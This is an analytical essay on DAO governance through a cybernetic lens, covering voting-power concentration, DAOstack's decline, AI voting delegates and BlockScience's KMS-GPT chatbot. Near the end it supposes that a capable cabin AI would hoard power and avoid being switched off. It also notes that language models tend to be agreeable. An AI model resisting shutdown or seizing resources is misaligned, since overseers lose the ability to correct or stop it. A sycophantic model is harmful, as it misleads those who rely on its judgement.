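For the cabin, it makes a practical difference whether the observer stands outside the system, as Nabben and colleagues have it, or is part of it, as von Foerster thought. Suppose that the cabin's users set its price and vote to raise it. Some can no longer afford to come, so they stop being users and lose their votes. At the next vote, the remaining users are happy with the price. An observer who only read the ledger would see contented voters and might conclude that the price was right. An observer following von Foerster's approach would look at the voters themselves, and at how their earlier decision had removed the people most likely to object.

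Von Foerster's view is better for anyone who has a vote. The outside position suits an auditor with no say in the rules, although even an auditor affects the system once members act on the report. Nabben and colleagues come close to accepting von Foerster's view when they argue for "human governors in the system" who can supply the social and environmental context the automation lacks.

The parts of a system can also respond to how they are measured. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. Their robots wander over a floor and estimate what share of its tiles are white (the correct answer is 25%). An earlier system rejected any estimate more than 10 percentage points from the swarm's average, and this rule was visible in a smart contract. Zakir and colleagues programmed some "smart" saboteurs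 to report estimates 9 points below the average, which dragged the swarm's estimate towards zero without breaking the rule.

Their solution was to have the robots judge one another. Each robot lists suspects using its own private method, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can't vote until they have contributed a set number of valid estimates. In simulations, requiring ten estimates instead of one led to fewer wrongful removals, while the swarm caught saboteurs about as well or better. The robots vote within this inner loop, but the researchers still chose how many estimates to require, much as 1Hive's members have to choose the value of *a*.

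### What happens in larger DAOs

The designers of conviction voting and the cabin were unusually interested in feedback. Most DAOs were designed less carefully, and two recent studies show the results.

In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs on Ethereum. These had the largest treasuries among DAOs that were open to the public and had held a vote in the previous six months. The researchers read each DAO's contracts and documentation and checked who held its tokens on 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the top ten holders had more than half the voting power.

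Pahari and colleagues trace part of this concentration to three mechanisms that DAOs had adopted for good reasons:

- **Registration** is meant to keep ineligible tokens, such as those in the DAO's own treasury, from voting. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require it, and on average only 21% of their eligible tokens are registered. Many of the rest sit on exchanges or in lending contracts, where their owners can't easily use them to vote.
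- **Staking** makes voters lock up their tokens, which deters people from buying tokens, passing a harmful proposal and selling again. None of the DAOs that use it has suffered such an attack. But the DAO Curve gives the most votes to holders who lock their tokens for four years, and many avoid the wait by going through an intermediary, which keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of Curve's voting power.
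- **Delegation** lets busy members pass their votes to someone better informed. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, this makes almost no difference to concentration. At Gitcoin, however, the top ten delegates have 19.5 percentage points more of the voting power than the top ten direct voters.

In cybernetic terms, each mechanism corrected one error and caused another that nobody was monitoring. The information was public, but to extract it, Pahari and colleagues had to run their own copy of Ethereum's full history and read the code of dozens of contracts. Nabben and colleagues' warning about poor monitoring applies here. They add that ineffective feedback can leave social, technical, economic and legal weaknesses.

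Davó (2025) studied failure more directly in *The rise and fall of DAOstack*. DAOstack, a platform for creating DAOs, raised $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018 and was abandoned by 2023. The study covers all 92 of its organisations, using blockchain records and interviews with six core users. Half of the organisations had three members or fewer. Only nine of the 23 with meaningful activity lasted more than a year. About 65% of the members of those 23 never voted, and the average proposal drew votes from 8% of members.

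DAOstack's designers had expected attention to be scarce, so they built a sensor meant to show members which proposals deserved their time. Anyone, including outsiders, could bet on whether a proposal would pass. If enough money backed it, the proposal was "boosted" and needed only a majority of the votes cast, instead of half of all voting power.

Of the boosted proposals, 97% passed, but this figure probably overstates how well the bettors could predict, because boosting made proposals easier to pass. The bettors were worse at spotting bad proposals, since 48% of those without a boost passed anyway. They weren't very independent either. Members backing their own DAO's proposals made 83% of the bets, and nearly a third of proposals had bets from their own creators. The betting was meant to measure the community's opinion, but it had become a way for members with money to speed up their own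 proposals.

DAOstack also tried to prevent the rich from buying influence. The community granted voting rights, called reputation, that couldn't be sold. Power still tended to be more concentrated in the larger DAOs, and in the most active one, dxDAO, 16 of 489 members on Ethereum held a majority. There were exceptions, such as Genesis Alpha, where a majority took 62 of 268 members. But spreading power more evenly didn't give Genesis Alpha a shared goal, and it disbanded in 2020 after its participants and the DAOstack team found that they wanted different things. Davó's figures also leave out whatever members settled in private chats, so the ledger may overstate or understate how equal their influence was.

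Some of these problems have known remedies. Pahari and colleagues recommend partial delegation, which would let an exchange register its customers' tokens and pass the votes back to the customers in proportion to what they own. 0x Protocol already lets a holder divide votes among several delegates, and it is the one DAO in the study where delegation made power less concentrated. Elsewhere, members would have to vote for the change. In most of the 48 DAOs, ten holders could block it, and it would dilute their own power.

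## How were these ideas applied to AI and automated decisions?

A DAO's ledger records how much its members paid for a piece of work, but not whether the people who did it felt cheated. Nabben and Zargham thought an ethnographer could find that out. In *The Ethnography of a 'Decentralized Autonomous Organization' (DAO)*, published in the 2022 proceedings of EPIC, a conference on ethnography in industry, they treat long observation from inside a group as feedback that sensors and logs can't provide.

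Zargham and Nabben followed GitcoinDAO for more than 12 months. Gitcoin was a crowdfunding platform for open-source software that became a DAO by giving governance tokens to its past users. Its voters were responsible for a treasury of $64 million. Only people with tokens could see the voting site. Zargham received some as a past user, while Nabben asked around until a contact sent her some over a chat app. An early vote was on whether pineapple was a legitimate pizza topping, and 54.53% of the 1,134 votes were in favour.

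Nabben and Zargham first recorded the DAO's purpose, its stakeholders, the threats those stakeholders faced and the weaknesses that exposed them. They then watched how people responded, compared the results with what those people had intended, and reported back to the members. During this work, they interviewed members, took part in votes and mapped the working groups, pools of money and lines of authority.

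The significant threats they found came from inside the DAO. Handing out tokens had given the new governors a lot of power, but nobody had set up a way to track or reward the people who did the daily work. The ledger wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it would have shown only that the tokens had gone out as planned. Members responded by splitting the work among "sub-DAOs" for jobs such as fraud detection and merchandise, and by tightening the rules on budgets. These changes made the DAO easier to run and gave the workers more freedom in how to pursue its goals, but the governors still set those goals.

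Nabben and Zargham also found much less automation than the DAO's rhetoric suggested. The main exception was a machine-learning system that flagged people who used several fake accounts to win more than their share of matching funds. An "algorithmic policy" divided the steps between the software and people. Zargham's engineers first ran the system, then handed it to the DAO's fraud group. Nabben and Zargham present the system as a success, but they were partly judging Zargham's own work, and they give no figures for how often it flagged honest users.

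The ethnography had trouble getting attention. When Zargham posted the map on the DAO's forum, it drew thanks and 11 heart emojis but little discussion. An ethnographer has to persuade busy people to read this kind of feedback, whereas a thermostat receives its sensor's readings automatically. Some of the pair's design suggestions became important to the DAO, but it did not take up others. Nabben and Zargham leave open how to measure whether their feedback made a difference.

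### Software that votes

Gitcoin's fraud system helped people make decisions, but the Governatooorr, from the software company Valory, cast votes itself. According to Delphi Digital's *Enter the Governatooorr*, members could delegate their tokens to it and choose a "good" or a "chaotic" setting. Several software agents asked ChatGPT about each proposal and agreed on an answer, since ChatGPT doesn't always give the same one. On the good setting the Governatooorr voted as ChatGPT suggested, and on the chaotic setting it did the opposite. The majority of those who had delegated tokens determined the setting, so, as Delphi Digital points out, a rival DAO could buy tokens and choose the chaotic setting.

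Valory meant this as a light-hearted experiment, but Nabben and Zargham treated it as a practical problem in *Governatooorr Guardrails*, a post of 9 November 2023 on what to consider when introducing automated governance agents.

More serious attempts followed. Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* describes AI delegates that vote according to a DAO's constitution and a "bias prompt", such as an instruction to favour public goods. The delegates had already voted in another organisation, ENS DAO, and Blockful planned to ask Arbitrum's members to delegate a million tokens to each of them.

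Karim Jedda built a system for Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on how to spend its treasury. In *Cybergov V0*, he explains why it uses three language models. If each is more likely than not to judge a proposal soundly, and they judge independently, a combined vote should do better than any one of them. If each is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two of the three are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. This modest gain shrinks if the models make the same mistakes, which is likely when they are trained on similar text. If each is right only 40% of the time, combining them lowers the accuracy to about 35%.

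Jedda put more work into letting others check the votes. The models run on public servers, and the system publishes their reasons along with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. Jedda admits to being able to forge the models' inputs, but not without leaving evidence. The system abstains when a proposal relies heavily on linked documents, because someone could change those after the vote. Members can ask for a new vote or suggest changes to the prompts. The published reasons are sometimes sensible. On *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*, one model abstained because the proposal asked for no money and contained nothing to approve or reject.

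But a hash proves only which text went in and which vote came out. The judgement could still be poor, and Jedda leaves the quality of the votes an open question.

Event Horizon, which votes in Arbitrum DAO with voting power that the DAO has lent it, gives each user a personal agent. The user tells the agent what they care about, and it votes for them until they say otherwise. Users created more than 120 agents in the first couple of weeks, and turnout in the pool rose from about 30 to over 100. Turnout no longer measures users' own participation, because an agent can vote while its user is asleep or has lost interest.

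Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents that match their users' wishes 95% of the time represent people better than ten humans voting for themselves. That depends on whether the agents' errors favor one side. At 95%, 50 of the 1,000 votes are wrong. These errors mostly cancel out if they go in both directions, but if the agents share a model that misreads a proposal in one direction, the errors shift the margin by 100 votes, which could decide a close contest.

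The 95% is also hypothetical. Event Horizon plans to ask users after votes whether their agents got it right, but it also treats continued use as a sign of satisfaction, which would count people who have forgotten about their agents as satisfied. The company can read users' conversations with their agents and freeze groups of agents that look suspicious. It concedes that this centralizes power, but defends it by arguing that users got their voting power for free.

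In the loops described earlier, software ran a system under existing rules while people in the outer loop changed the rules. AI delegates now vote in that outer loop, so far mostly on proposals that people wrote. Vendors describe agents that recommend changes to voting rules, but *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of such projects, reports no verified deployment. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current DAO caps the share of votes that AI agents may hold. A cap would be hard to enforce, since a wallet address doesn't show whether a person or a program is using it.

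In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin proposed personal agents that would learn from members' past actions and vote for them, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore, which promotes a rival system, agrees that turnout is too low but wants people to cast their own votes in secret.

### A chatbot at BlockScience

Nabben studied a smaller use of AI firsthand. BlockScience, Zargham's firm, had a searchable database of its documents, but Nabben told colleagues they didn't use it. On a weekly call, Nabben said it would be cool to talk to the database through something like ChatGPT. Two days later, the firm's Slack had a chatbot called KMS-GPT (for "knowledge management system"), though it couldn't answer questions yet. In September 2023, Nabben posted lessons from such an experiment under the title *Constituting an AI*.

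KMS-GPT used a closed model from OpenAI, which BlockScience supplemented with its own documents. The software converted each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When someone asked a question, the software found the passages whose numbers were closest to the question's and sent them to the model along with the question. BlockScience did not train the model further. Orion Reed, who led the project, thought that doing so would cost a lot and add little.

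Nabben gathered evidence over several months from call recordings, Slack threads, interviews and conversations with the chatbot. Nabben had helped to inspire the system under study and was also doing other contract work for BlockScience, so von Foerster's point that the observer belongs to the system clearly applies. This position gave Nabben access that an outsider wouldn't have had, but also reasons to judge the system favorably.

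One problem was an unplanned feedback loop. KMS-GPT's answers in public Slack channels became part of the data it searched. When someone asked a general question such as "What is KMS?", it could find its own earlier answer and repeat it. It might therefore treat a wrong answer as evidence that the answer was right. Reed and Zargham discussed letting staff mark answers with a red or green circle, so that the software would be less likely to retrieve the bad ones.

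The other corrections came from people in different parts of the firm:

- Nick Hirannet, the chief operating officer, asked what data the team had fed into the chatbot and whether it might breach confidentiality agreements. The team had used published work, public code, internal Slack channels open to all staff and other material that wasn't specific to client projects.
- The operations team wrote a policy on language models, with ChatGPT's help, which covered confidentiality and when to cite a model. The firm also kept KMS-GPT out of client work and external publications during the experiment.
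- The developers made the chatbot list up to five sources for an answer. It had earlier defined one of Nabben's own concepts without crediting Nabben.

Nabben calls this approach "AI as a constituted system". People constitute an AI when they choose its model, data, servers, permissions and rules, and decide who will deal with its mistakes. Accountability then means that these people accept responsibility for what the system does and that others can hold them to it. At BlockScience, the operations council questioned Reed when it wanted the chatbot's behaviour explained. The chatbot could produce an explanation, but it couldn't be dismissed or fix the problem.

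Nabben found that this worked because the firm was small, with a clear purpose and a known authority, and expected it to be much harder across many organisations with different aims. That seems right, but this was an easy test even for a single firm. It was one case, at a company full of systems engineers, and the people who used the chatbot also governed it. If a company uses a similar system to screen job applicants, the people it harms are outside the company and can't use its Slack to complain. No one at BlockScience had to answer for a serious leak either, so the case is better evidence of who would take responsibility than of whether they would do so under pressure.

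Nabben contrasts this local approach with constitutional AI, in which the AI company Anthropic uses written principles to train a model. Nabben objects that principles alone don't establish who is accountable, and that large populations can't easily agree on them. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because BlockScience added its local rules to a general-purpose model whose behaviour OpenAI had already shaped for millions of other users.

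### What the cabin should maximise

BlockScience's staff kept asking what their chatbot was for. In a 2024 paper on No1s1, the meditation cabin with its own wallet, Nabben and colleagues consider what might happen if nobody asked that about the cabin. A cabin that only maximised revenue would raise its occupancy and prices and cut spending on cleaning and maintenance. It might become very efficient but drift from its purpose.

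Suppose cleaning the cabin costs $20, and leaving it dirty loses one $15 booking. The cabin earns more by staying dirty, so it never pays for cleaning. Its battery, door and wallet work, but its sensors don't detect that a visitor is too disgusted to meditate. Nabben and colleagues conclude that people must supply the missing context, for example by adding goals for sustainability or for including people with less money.

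Nabben and colleagues call this danger "instrumental convergence", but in AI safety that term normally means that agents with different goals tend to adopt the same subgoals. A cabin that maximised revenue and one that maximised hours of meditation might both hoard battery charge and try to avoid being switched off, because each needs power to pursue its goal. The dirty cabin's problem is simpler. Its designers wanted a good place to meditate but gave it the goal of making money. The mix-up may come from "paperclip maximisation", which they also mention, because that thought experiment involves both problems. A powerful AI with the badly specified goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in doing so seizes resources that would be useful for almost any goal.

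The two problems need different remedies. Adding cleanliness to the cabin's objective might fix the first, but it wouldn't stop a very capable cabin from hoarding power, since a clean cabin needs electricity too. To prevent that, people would have to limit the means it can use, perhaps with a spending cap and a switch it can't override.

Human governors don't guarantee a better goal, either. If the cabin's investors hold all the votes, they may also choose to maximise revenue. The argument therefore depends on who governs and whether they hear from the visitors.

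### When someone else owns the model

No1s1's governors could rewrite its objective, but BlockScience couldn't do that with OpenAI's model. Zargham answered that the firm governed the whole assembly of data, uses and outputs, rather than the language model alone. Looking at the whole assembly helps a customer find things to change, but it can make the customer's control seem more complete than it is. Neither Nabben nor Zargham lists what an organisation can and can't control when it rents a model. The following division is an inference from the BlockScience case and from how companies commonly supply such models.

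| Part of the governance surface | What the organisation can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which of its documents the model can search | The text on which the supplier trained the model |
| Access | Who may use the model, and through which channels | How the supplier's own systems handle the queries |
| Instructions | The prompt that tells the model how to behave | The habits it acquired in training |
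| Permitted uses | Which tasks staff may give it, and which need a person's approval | The supplier's terms and the model's built-in refusals |
| Withdrawal | Whether to keep using it or switch to another | When the supplier alters or retires it |

A large customer may be able to negotiate some of the items in the right-hand column, such as how long the supplier stores the customer's queries, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. BlockScience's privacy settings depended partly on OpenAI not changing its policies.

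Jedda notes that language models tend to be agreeable, which is a bad trait in a system that judges requests for money, and so instructs Cybergov's models not to be. The instruction may help, but the tendency remains in the model, and Jedda can find out how well the instruction works only by watching the votes.

In engineering terms, the organisation can observe what the model writes but can't reliably infer why, and it can control the model only through what it sends. The supplier may also change the model without the organisation doing anything, as if someone in another city could recalibrate your thermostat so that setting it to 20 degrees might no longer heat the room to 20 degrees.

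An organisation can partly protect itself by building its own feedback loop. It could ask the model a fixed set of questions with known answers every week and investigate when the model's answers change. BlockScience's staff did something like this informally when they asked KMS-GPT and ordinary ChatGPT the same question. For a DAO's voting delegate, the test could be a set of old proposals, including some that turned out to be scams.

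Running a model on its own machines would give the organisation more control, because it could train the model further and nobody else could change the version it used. BlockScience moved in this direction when it revived the project as "KMS-LLM" and explored other models, including Mistral, to avoid depending on one supplier. But the organisation would still find it very hard to inspect the training that a downloaded model had already received.

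Withdrawal is the last resort, and its value depends on how well people can manage without the model. Nabben came to think of KMS-GPT as part of their own memory, which saved them from remembering where the firm kept its reimbursement forms. The more staff rely on such a system, the harder it is to switch off, and the less seriously the supplier will take a threat to leave. An organisation that wants to remain able to withdraw should occasionally practise working without the model. BlockScience got this practice unintentionally, because KMS-GPT at first ran on Reed's laptop and was unavailable whenever Reed closed it.
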